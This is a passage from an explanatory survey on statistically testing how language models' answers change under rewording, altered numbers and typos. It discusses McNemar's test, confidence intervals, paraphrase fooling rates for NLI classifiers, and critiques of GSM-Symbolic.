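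Subtracting the floor from the failure rate can make a noisy model look stable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other texts. It measured how often each judge agreed with itself on identical instructions and on reworded ones, and took the difference. A judge that chose between two verdicts by tossing a coin would agree with itself half the time in both cases, so the difference would be zero. For this reason, the paper doesn't interpret the difference if a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical instructions.

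A rerun shows whether the alteration had any effect, but not whether the feature the tester meant to change was responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% may not reflect gender bias.

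### Testing whether losses exceed gains

In the table of 100 questions, the model lost 12 items and gained 7. If the alteration made no difference to accuracy, each of the 19 changed results would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The tester can therefore ask how often 19 tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 7 or more unevenly. This is the exact form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. With *b* losses, *c* gains and *m* = *b* + *c*, the two-sided p-value is

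$$p=\min\left(1,\;2\sum_{x=\max(b,c)}^{m}\binom{m}{x}\frac{1}{2^{m}}\right)$$

Here *p* is about 0.36, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. A test with 1,000 questions and the same proportions would have 120 losses and 70 gains, and *p* would be about 0.00035. The net drop is 5 points in both cases, but only the larger test gives good evidence that the alteration lowers accuracy.

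The calculation leaves out items whose result did not change, because they give no information about the balance of losses and gains. Many studies use an approximation that is easier to compute. For example, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) with a chi-square distribution, which also gives a p-value of about 0.36 here. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which counts only an excess of losses and halves the p-value to 0.18. A one-sided test is fair if the tester decided beforehand to look only for losses. A tester who tries many alterations must also correct for the number of tests.

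A large p-value does not show that the alteration is harmless. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the chance of detecting a real difference with McNemar's test depends on the size of the difference, the number of items, and how often the two sets of results agree. If an alteration really turned 12% of results from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, a test with 100 items would detect the drop in accuracy at the usual 5% threshold less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 600 items.

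McNemar's test cannot detect inconsistency when a model's losses and gains balance. Kübler and colleagues tried two forms of compression on Llama 3.1 8B. The first changed 8.7% of the model's results but left accuracy practically unchanged. The second changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.000017). They conclude that net losses are a better sign of damage than changed results, partly because there is no principled way to say in advance how many results should change by chance.

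That conclusion is suitable for checking whether compression has made a model worse overall. But a model that gives different answers to equivalent questions is unreliable even if its average accuracy stays the same. To test for this, the tester can run each original input twice and its altered version once, then compare the second run with the altered version. Among the items answered correctly on the first run, let *b* be the number that fail only when altered and *c* the number that fail only on the rerun. McNemar's test on *b* and *c* then shows whether the alteration causes more failures than chance variation between runs.

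### Confidence intervals and related inputs

A confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured a rate. If researchers repeated a study many times with new items of the same kind, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the net drop with one altered version per item, an approximate interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

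With 12 losses and 7 gains among 100 items, this gives 5 points plus or minus 8.5, and with 1,000 items in the same proportions, 5 plus or minus 2.7. Treating the 70% and the 65% as coming from two unrelated sets of 100 items would widen the smaller study's margin to 13 points. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the differences item by item, which adds precision without requiring more items.

For a single failure rate *r*, the Wilson interval works well even when failures are rare:

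$$\frac{r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Twelve failures in 100 items give an interval from 7.0% to 19.8%. If there are no failures, the interval runs from zero to 3.7%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, and the altered versions of one item are not. If a model misreads a question in one wording, it will probably misread it in others. Ten versions each of 100 questions therefore contain less information than 1,000 separate questions. The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of failures for each item, written *F̄*ᵢ, and then treat each item as one observation. The standard error of the per-variation rate is then

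$$\mathrm{SE}(R)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar F_i-R\right)^2}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this. For a rate of 5%, treating all 1,000 altered inputs as independent gives a margin of 1.4 points. If five items account for all 50 failures, the correct margin is 4.3 points. Writing more versions of the same questions would not reduce it, but adding questions would.

Another remedy is the bootstrap. The tester draws *n* items at random from the original *n*, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates. Each draw must include all versions of an item, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

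Larger groups of related items also affect the standard error. On DROP, where many questions share a paragraph, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The HANS pairs came from only 30 sentence templates, so they give a very precise estimate of accuracy on those templates but much less information about other sentence structures. Models can be related as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their judges by the company that trained them, and two of their four claims did not hold under this stricter analysis.

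Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

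### Measuring changes in probability

All the rates so far depend on whether an answer changed, which ignores how close the model was to changing it. If a model gives its probability for each possible answer, the tester can compare these probabilities before and after the alteration. Call them *P* and *Q*, and let *M* be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

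where the sums run over the possible answers *a*. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and 1 if *P* and *Q* have no possible answer in common.

| Probability of "yes" before and after | Does the answer change? | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% → 49% | Yes | 0.0003 |
| 95% → 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 95% → 5% | Yes | 0.71 |

Counting changed answers means that a shift in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% counts as a failure and a shift from 95% to 85% does not, although the divergence is about 70 times as large for the second shift. Yang and colleagues found that divergences were much better than counts at detecting real effects. For each question, they calculate the divergence for the change of interest and subtract the divergence for a harmless paraphrase that alters about as many words. The average difference shows whether the change of interest has a larger effect.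 The paraphrase is necessary because a divergence can't be negative, so random shifts add up instead of canceling.

The divergence does not show whether a shift goes in the direction the tester suspects. Yang and colleagues used a separate regression to test direction and found a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

The main obstacle is getting the probabilities. Shimgekar and colleagues could calculate a related measure of uncertainty for their open models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probabilities are even harder to get when a model reasons in writing before answering, because the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. In that case, the tester has to run each input many times and count the answers. Two batches of runs on the same input will differ somewhat by chance,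 so this estimate also needs a noise floor.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues' *Brittlebench* divides the variation in a model's results between the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the prompt, the text given to the model. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of the versions of item *i* that the model answers correctly, and *ā* its average over all items. The variance of the individual right-or-wrong results then splits exactly into two parts:

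$$\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i)}_{\text{prompt wording}}$$

Three imaginary models, each with an accuracy of 75% over all versions, illustrate the split. The first gets 75 of 100 items right in every version and the other 25 wrong in every version, so none of its variation comes from wording. The second gets three of every four versions of each item right, so all of its variation comes from wording. The third gets half the items right in every version and gets half the versions of each remaining item right, so two thirds of its variation comes from wording.

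The researchers applied changes such as typos, extra spaces, irrelevant instructions and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in performance for most of the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

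The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging change to individual words or spacing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for the most damaging paraphrase. Each figure is the drop from the single worst change, averaged over whole benchmarks. An any-of-k rate would instead use the worst version of each question.

The researchers ran each version only once, so the share of variation they attribute to wording includes random variation between runs. They therefore treat this share as an upper limit. It also depends on which changes the tester includes. A large share does not necessarily mean many errors, because a model that is nearly always right varies little, and wording could account for most of that variation.

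Items that the model gets wrong in every version count entirely as difficulty, even if a faulty rule causes the errors. For example, BERT's errors on the subject–object swaps in HANS would add nothing to the wording share, because a model that applies the same wrong rule every time is consistent.

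## Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning

A model should give the same answer to two sentences that mean the same thing. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, turned this principle into an invariance test for NLI models. In one of their examples, the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow." entails "Sweat built up upon his face.", so it must also entail "The sweat had built up on his face." A model that labels the two hypotheses differently has made at least one mistake.

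### How the test works

The researchers tested six classifiers that other groups had trained on MNLI. For each model, they followed five steps:

1. Run the model on the original premise and hypothesis, and keep the item only if the label is correct.
2. Have a second language model, Google's Flan-T5-XL, rephrase the hypothesis. The premise stays the same.
3. Give the tested model the original hypothesis and the paraphrase as an NLI pair, once in each order. Accept the paraphrase only if the model answers "entailment" both times.
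4. Repeat until there are five different accepted paraphrases.
5. Put each paraphrase in place of the original hypothesis and see whether the label changes.

Write *M*(*a*, *b*) for the label that the model gives when *a* is the premise and *b* the hypothesis. With *h* for the original hypothesis and *h*′ for the paraphrase, the acceptance rule in step 3 is

$$M(h,h')=\text{entailment}\quad\text{and}\quad M(h',h)=\text{entailment}$$

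If two sentences *h* and *h*′ entail each other, any premise *p* has the same logical relation to both. If *p* entails *h*, it also entails *h*′, because *h* entails *h*′. If *p* contradicts *h*, it also contradicts *h*′, because *h*′ can't be true when *h* is false. If *p* neither entails nor contradicts *h*, the same is true of *h*′, because determining whether one is true would determine whether the other is. A model's predictions are therefore inconsistent if it predicts that *h* and *h*′ entail each other but gives them different labels for the same premise.

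The argument holds exactly for strict logical entailment. NLI datasets use a looser standard, roughly what a reader would infer, and a chain of two likely inferences can be weaker than either one. This should matter little here because the paraphrases were close to the originals. The average MNLI hypothesis was about 14 words long and shared 13 of them with its paraphrase. Two annotators also checked 100 pairs and judged 99% of them equivalent.

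### The relaxed and strict fooling rates

The relaxed fooling rate is the share of items for which at least one of the five paraphrases changes the label. If *n*′ is the number of items that the model first answered correctly, then

$$r_r=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,M(p_i,h'_{ij})\neq M(p_i,h_i)\ \text{for at least one } j\in\{1,\dots,5\}\Big]$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

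The formula printed in the paper instead counts the items where *R* ≠ 1 for at least one paraphrase, with *R* defined as 1 when the two labels differ. These are the items for which some paraphrase leaves the label unchanged. They include every item whose label never changed, so a model whose label changed on 12.9% of items would get a rate of at least 87.1%. The paper's explanation and results fit the version above, so the inequality sign is evidently a mistake. The formula for the strict rate has the same problem, and Arakelyan's thesis reprints both formulas.

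The strict fooling rate is meant to measure the most serious label changes, from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. Neutral has no opposite, so the researchers count every change away from it as a strict failure.

### Results by dataset, label and model

The table shows relaxed fooling rates on MNLI and on two datasets that the models had not trained on, SNLI and ANLI. SNLI is an older dataset, and ANLI is a deliberately difficult one collected in three rounds.

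| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | MNLI | SNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART large | 90.1% | 12.4% | 15.5% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| DistilBART | 87.2% | 16.8% | 23.7% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 90.6% | 11.6% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| DeBERTa base | 88.8% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 49.0% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| DeBERTa large | 91.3% | 11.5% | 13.4% | 37.9% | 44.0% | 44.7% |
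| DeBERTa extra-large | 91.4% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 30.7% | 46.5% | 42.4% |
| Average | 89.9% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 41.3% | 48.5% | 48.2% |

Classifiers like these do not choose words at random, so rerunning one on an identical input should almost never change the label. The paraphrases therefore caused the label changes.

The paper gives an average rate of 12.9% on MNLI and 23.7% on the other datasets. The second figure weights each dataset by its full size, although the test used only the items that a model had answered correctly. Weighting by the items tested lowers it to about 20%. The very high rates on ANLI are also hard to interpret, because the models' accuracy in rounds 2 and 3 was between 27% and 39%, and guessing would get about 33%. Many of their correct answers there were probably lucky guesses, so it is not surprising that a small change in wording led to different answers.

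Arakelyan and colleagues report that more than half of the label changes were to the logical opposite. The results by label do not support this:

| Correct label | MNLI relaxed | MNLI strict | SNLI relaxed | SNLI strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.4% | 2.8% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Neutral | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Contradiction | 11.2% | 3.7% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| All | 12.9% | 6.6% | 16.5% | 10.2% |

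Most failures on MNLI were changes between neutral and one of the other labels. Only 2.8% of entailments turned into contradictions, and 3.7% of contradictions into entailments. If the three labels were equally common, neutral items would account for about two thirds of the strict rate, because any change from neutral counts. The main exception to this pattern of milder changes is SNLI, where about half of the entailments that changed at all became contradictions with at least one paraphrase.

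The researchers also conclude that larger models are almost as sensitive as smaller ones outside MNLI. They base this on three sizes of DeBERTa, but the results favor larger models more than they suggest. The extra-large version had a lower rate than the base version on all five test sets, although it did worse than the middle version on two. *RoParQ* (2025), which tested newer language models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions, likewise found that consistency usually improves with size but that gaps remain.

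DistilBART is a smaller model trained to imitate BART, which is called distillation. Its fooling rate was higher than BART's on every dataset, by 1.0 to 9.4 percentage points and by 5.7 on average. The paper gives the average gap as 18.4%, which is too large to be in percentage points and doesn't match a simple relative increase. Distillation may well have made the model more sensitive to wording, but one distilled model is little evidence that it generally does.

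### How much accuracy the models lost

The 12.9% and 23.7% are any-of-five rates, but the paper's abstract describes them as degradations in performance, which makes them sound like losses of accuracy. A rate of 12.9% implies a per-variation rate between 2.6% and 12.9%, by the bounds given earlier.

The models had answered every tested item correctly before it was paraphrased, so the per-variation failure rate equals the loss of accuracy on those items. The loss over all of MNLI would be smaller. The models originally answered about 90% of MNLI correctly, so failures on those items would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 to 11.6 points. Paraphrasing the remaining 10% would turn some wrong answers into right ones and offset part of the loss.

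An earlier experiment shows how large this offset can be. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) reworded the premise, the hypothesis or both in items from an older entailment dataset. Crowdworkers checked the new sentences for grammar and meaning, and the researchers then removed the 4% of items whose correct label had changed anyway. This left 1,126 pairs of original and reworded items, each labelled entailed or not entailed.

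RoBERTa changed its answer on 8.0% of the pairs. The rate was 5.5% when its first answer was right and 20.9% when it was wrong. The changes corrected nearly as many answers as they spoiled, so its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. OpenAI's GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed its answers slightly more often (10.1% of pairs, compared with 9.5%). These rates are close to per-variation rates because the researchers generally kept only the best paraphrase of each sentence. RoBERTa's 5.5% is within the range of 2.3% to 11.6% implied by its any-of-five rate on MNLI, although the datasets differ.

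Verma and colleagues also found that rewording both sentences changed predictions more often than rewording one, by 3.6 to 5.0 points for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Arakelyan and colleagues reworded only the hypothesis.

Publishing both kinds of rate avoids the confusion. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines one rate of each kind.

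### Changes in the models' confidence

Arakelyan and colleagues also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each paraphrase moved the model's label probabilities. The average divergence was 0.51 higher for paraphrases that changed the label than for those that did not. Yet by a standard measure of sentence similarity, the paraphrases that changed the label were no further from the originals than the rest. The researchers conclude that tiny changes in wording cause large changes in the models' decisions.

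Part of this difference follows from how they divided the cases. If a model gives entailment a probability of 95%, that probability must fall to 50% or less before the model's prediction can change. That drop alone requires a divergence of at least 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. A paraphrase that leaves the label unchanged has no such minimum. Some gap between the groups was therefore certain if the models started out confident, as these mostly did.

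The gap seems larger than the minimum, if the paper uses the same scale. The researchers' second measure, the standard deviation of the three label probabilities, supports this. It is 0.47 if the model is certain of one label and 0.24 if it is evenly split between two. It was about 0.1 lower for paraphrases that changed the label than for the original items, so many of the models' new, wrong answers must have been fairly confident rather than near ties.

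It is less clear that rewording caused the drop in confidence. The comparison uses all the original items, including those whose labels never changed, and the models may already have been less sure of the vulnerable items in their original wording. Comparing each paraphrase with its own original would show whether rewording lowered confidence.

### Who decides that two sentences are equivalent

When the tested model also judges whether paraphrases are valid, testers can show that it is inconsistent by its own standard. But the procedure then discards any valid paraphrases that the model fails to recognize, and these may be the wordings it handles worst.

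Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, considered using NLI models to check paraphrases but found them too strict. One of their problems is to judge whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They allow "The man got a discount" to become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". The new sentence supports the same conclusion, but a two-way entailment check would reject it because it adds details that the old one does not entail.

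They instead had crowdworkers write the rewordings and checked all of them by hand, which gave 7,782 versions of 1,000 problems. To measure consistency, they used the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. If *θ* is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, and E is the average over problems, this is

$$P_C=E\left[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2\right]=1-2\,E\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]$$

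A model's consistency is the chance that it gets two random wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If it gets four in five wordings of a problem right, that chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The chance that one is right and the other wrong, averaged over problems, is twice the part of the variance that *Brittlebench* attributes to wording. RoBERTa's consistency was between 86% and 92% on four datasets, after a correction for how the researchers had selected the problems, so a second wording changed whether it was right in 8% to 14% of cases.

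Srikanth and colleagues then used two language models to paraphrase the same problems, and again checked the paraphrases by hand. RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written versions for three of the four datasets. The human-written versions differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar. Tests that rely on light machine edits, such as the roughly one-word changes on MNLI, may therefore underestimate how often ordinary differences in phrasing affect a model.

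A faulty judge can also raise the fooling rate. The copies of BERT that relied on word matching would probably predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" entail each other. If the test included such a pair as a paraphrase, it would count a model's correct change of label as a failure. The annotators' 99% suggests that this was rare, but with a sample of 100, about 5% of the paraphrases could still have been invalid. The sample was also drawn at random from all pairs, and invalid paraphrases are likely to be more common among the pairs that changed a label.

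Finally, the test material depended on the model being tested. The items kept in step 1 and the paraphrases accepted in step 3 differed across the six models, so some of the differences between their fooling rates may come from the material.

Using a separate judge to check paraphrases allows every model to be tested on the same set. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information, then applied the two-way entailment check with a BART model trained on MNLI. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged 92% to 98% equivalent, depending on the dataset. The researchers also rejected any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, a rule that would have excluded the average MNLI paraphrase in the older study. With an outside judge, however,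 a changed answer no longer contradicts anything the tested model has accepted, so the strength of the evidence depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Paraphrase tests on newer language models

The six classifiers date from 2019 to 2021 and are far smaller than today's language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) tested three later models, including Llama 3.1 70B and a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its 36 expected relations covered four tasks, including NLI with items from SNLI. In one case, GPT-4 labeled a statement that a man was performing as neutral, which was correct because he might have been playing at home. When the researchers reworded the input, GPT-4 changed the label to entailment.

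Across all four tasks, paraphrased inputs violated the expected relation 17% of the time. Unchanged inputs did so 10% of the time, which is the noise floor, so rewording accounts for perhaps 7 points. This estimate is rough, because the researchers judged only 62% of the 967 failures they inspected, of all kinds, to be real errors. NLI was easier to score than some of the other tasks because its answers are fixed labels, whereas automatic comparison of free-text answers often flagged two acceptable answers as a contradiction.

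Newer studies often use other tasks. Faghih and colleagues asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions, always taking the most probable answer to limit random variation. Rewording usually lowered average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. On the factual dataset TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4.1 fell from 76.3% to 73.7%. But for some models, up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions had conflicting results, such as one right answer and one wrong one. This is again a rate per question, so any single rewording is less likely to change the result.

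Checking scientific claims is one of the classification tasks closest to NLI. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models a table or figure from a paper and a claim about it, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. They then had a language model rewrite the claims in ways that researchers commonly request. Accuracy did not drop significantly for most models. Correcting the grammar changed the average probability of "supported" by at most 2.6 points for any model.

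Rewriting claims in a more cautious tone had a larger effect. It raised the probability of "supported" in all 11 models, by 2.4 to 9.0 points for claims that the evidence refuted. This is not clearly a mistake, because "approximately 46.6%" is a weaker claim than "46.6%" and a careful reader should also find it easier to support. Annotators judged 81.8% of the rewritten claims consistent with the originals, in a check that covered the cautious tone and three other kinds of rewriting. A tester who wants to measure sensitivity to wording alone should leave out hedges, or specify separately how they should change the model's output.

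Rewording the instructions can matter more than rewording the input. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions in three ways, the new labels matched the original ones 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. On the study's multi-level exposure scale, the three new versions agreed with each other to within one level on 99.8% of tasks, while each agreed with the original to within one level on 96% to 98%. This suggests that the rewritten instructions may have shared a small change in meaning, and that not all the disagreement was random sensitivity to phrasing.

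A newer paper, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), found that rewording 262 questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the overall choices of four models. The questions asked, for instance, whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and independent judges checked that they kept the same meaning and constraints. Because the comparison used overall rates, opposite changes on individual questions could have canceled out.

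Typos seem to reduce strong models' accuracy more than light rewording does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, introduced a typo into one word in ten on four reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 5.0 to 9.3 points with its reasoning mode off and by 8.7 to 14.7 points with it on, depending on the kind of typo. Unlike a paraphrase in ordinary words, a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments when the text is converted into tokens, the units a model processes. A study that averages results for typos and paraphrases together can therefore make a model look more sensitive to phrasing than it is.

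A model can also give stable answers without reasoning well. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on NLI items and other language tasks after removing words from them. They also wrote 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without MNLI's accidental cues. Removing the small grammatical words that carried those cues reversed this advantage. The researchers conclude that robustness on familiar NLI benchmarks comes largely from shortcuts in the data. A paraphrase that keeps 13 of 14 words will usually keep such cues, so a model that relies on them could have a low fooling rate. A tester could check for this by paraphrasing new items written without the cues and seeing whether the model's answers are equally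 stable.

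## Altering mathematics problems to test language models

Altered mathematics problems are easier to check than paraphrases, which somebody must judge to have the same meaning as the original. A tester who knows how to calculate a problem's answer can change the numbers and calculate it again, producing as many new problems with known answers as the test needs.

### Turning a problem into a template

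Much of this work uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, use this problem to show how a template works. Write *a* for the April sales and *d* for the number that divides them to give the May sales. Then

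$$\text{total}=a+\frac{a}{d}$$

The original has *a* = 48 and *d* = 2, so the answer is 72. With *a* = 30 and *d* = 5, the answer becomes 36, and "half as many" must change to "a fifth as many". A version with "5 clips in May" would look similar but have the answer 35. The tester also has to choose values that give whole numbers of clips, since 48 clips in April and a divisor of 5 would mean Natalia sold 9.6 clips in May.

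A tester can vary more than the numbers:

| What changes | Example | Correct answer | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Omar sells the clips | 72 | The model depends on familiar wording |
| Numbers | 30 clips in April, a fifth as many in May | 36 | It memorized the original, or it calculates badly |
| Number of steps | She also sells 10 clips in June | 82 | It loses track in longer problems |
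| Irrelevant details | Four of her friends are siblings | 72 | It tries to use every number in the text |
| Story | A baker sells loaves | 72 | It recognizes stories, not relations between quantities |
| Layout | The words are in reverse order | 72 | It can't recover the text |
| Missing facts | She sells "some" clips in April | None | It answers from the form of the question |

Most of these failures have more than one possible cause, and much of the disagreement about such tests is over which cause applies.

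The method also works for much harder problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, wrote templates for olympiad problems. One template takes the three side lengths of a triangle and calculates the length of a particular segment in seven steps. It accepts only triangles in which one side is more than twice as long as another.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of test famous. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. A model's accuracy varied from set to set, and most models scored lower on average than on the original 100 problems. Accuracy also fell when the researchers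 added one or two clauses to the problems.

The largest drops in accuracy came from a test called NoOp (for "no operation"), which added a clause that seemed relevant, and often contained a number, but had no effect on the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop for any model was 65%. *GSM-Symbolic* hypothesizes that language models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce steps from their training data.

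### Chance, larger numbers and the smaller drops

Changing names and numbers gave weaker evidence for that hypothesis than adding irrelevant clauses did. The scores of a model with 80% accuracy will vary by chance between sets of 100 unrelated problems, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applies this to the published scores. Llama 3 8B got 74% of the original problems right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval from about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 new sets ranged from about 69% to 81%, so the variation was no larger than expected by chance.

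The same critique tested the change in each model's average score and found a significant change for only four of the 25 models, one of which did better on the altered problems. But this test had little statistical power, because the original paper gave no results for individual questions and the critique couldn't pair each altered problem with its original. When it tested seven models together, one from each of seven families, the evidence for a general decline was borderline (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

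Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again and so had the individual results. They modeled the probability *P* of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+u_t+\beta V+\delta\gamma$$

Here *u*ₜ is the difficulty of template *t*, and *V* is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. A negative *β* means that new versions are harder than their originals. The last term accounts for the size of the numbers. When the researchers first left it out, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in performance.

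If the new versions made no difference, about one of the 20 models would show such a result at a 5% threshold, so eight is hard to explain by chance alone. However, some of the models are closely related, and the eight include Llama 3 8B, the model that had improved in the original data. The test found no clear change for the other 12, but they may still have changed.

The new problems also had larger numbers. In one original, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 14 bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original problem. A post in ICLR Blogposts used tests of simple addition to estimate how much the larger numbers reduce accuracy. With the template's ranges, the small model Phi-3.5-mini should get the three calculations right about 95%, 94% and 92% of the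 time, and all three right 82% of the time. With smaller ranges that include the original numbers, it should get all three right 87% of the time. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that the model lost on GSM-Symbolic. But this estimate comes from one template, and the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives a difference of only 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. Their measure of number size, *γ*, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem. The original toy problem has a *γ* of 5.1. A new version with 250 toys, of which 60 are blocks, 50 are animals and 40 are rings, has a *γ* of 7.5. Once the researchers allowed for *γ*, only four of the eight models still showed a significant change. Larger numbers are therefore a plausible cause of the change in the other four, although an effect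 can lose significance without disappearing.

The researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt to find the causes of the errors. The small model Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions after two rewordings, but not when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Gemma 2B did as well on the new versions as on the originals when the prompt had it list the known quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number referred to which quantity. Only two models gave results for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. The researchers based these diagnoses only on the models' answers and did not examine their internal calculations.

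Both critiques argue that an arithmetic slip is not a reasoning error. A tester can reasonably disagree, since a model that consistently fails with three-digit numbers has a systematic fault. But this fault differs from the one Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed, and giving models a calculator would largely fix it.

### Changing numbers automatically

Barker and colleagues tried to test how changing a problem's numbers affects models, without making the arithmetic much harder or writing templates by hand. In their method, a language model extracts a formula from each problem, and code checks that the formula gives the known answer. The model then proposes new numbers and lists the words to change, and code makes the changes and calculates the new answer.

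The researchers altered problems that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly, then tested three models on the new versions. On the altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS got 87.8% right, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 80.6%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B got 74.2%. The researchers measured each model's drop from 100%, which gives 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points.

This exaggerates the effect for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4, because only GPT-OSS had answered all the originals correctly. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the original 2,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659, so DeepSeek-R1 can have solved at most 88.0% of the problems that GPT-OSS solved. The limit for Gemma 4 is 86.3%. If the problems in the final test were typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek-R1 lost at most about 7 points and Gemma 4 at most about 12. Part of GPT-OSS's 12.2-point drop also comes from originals it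 solved by luck, which would account for about 3 points by the rough noise-floor formula given earlier.

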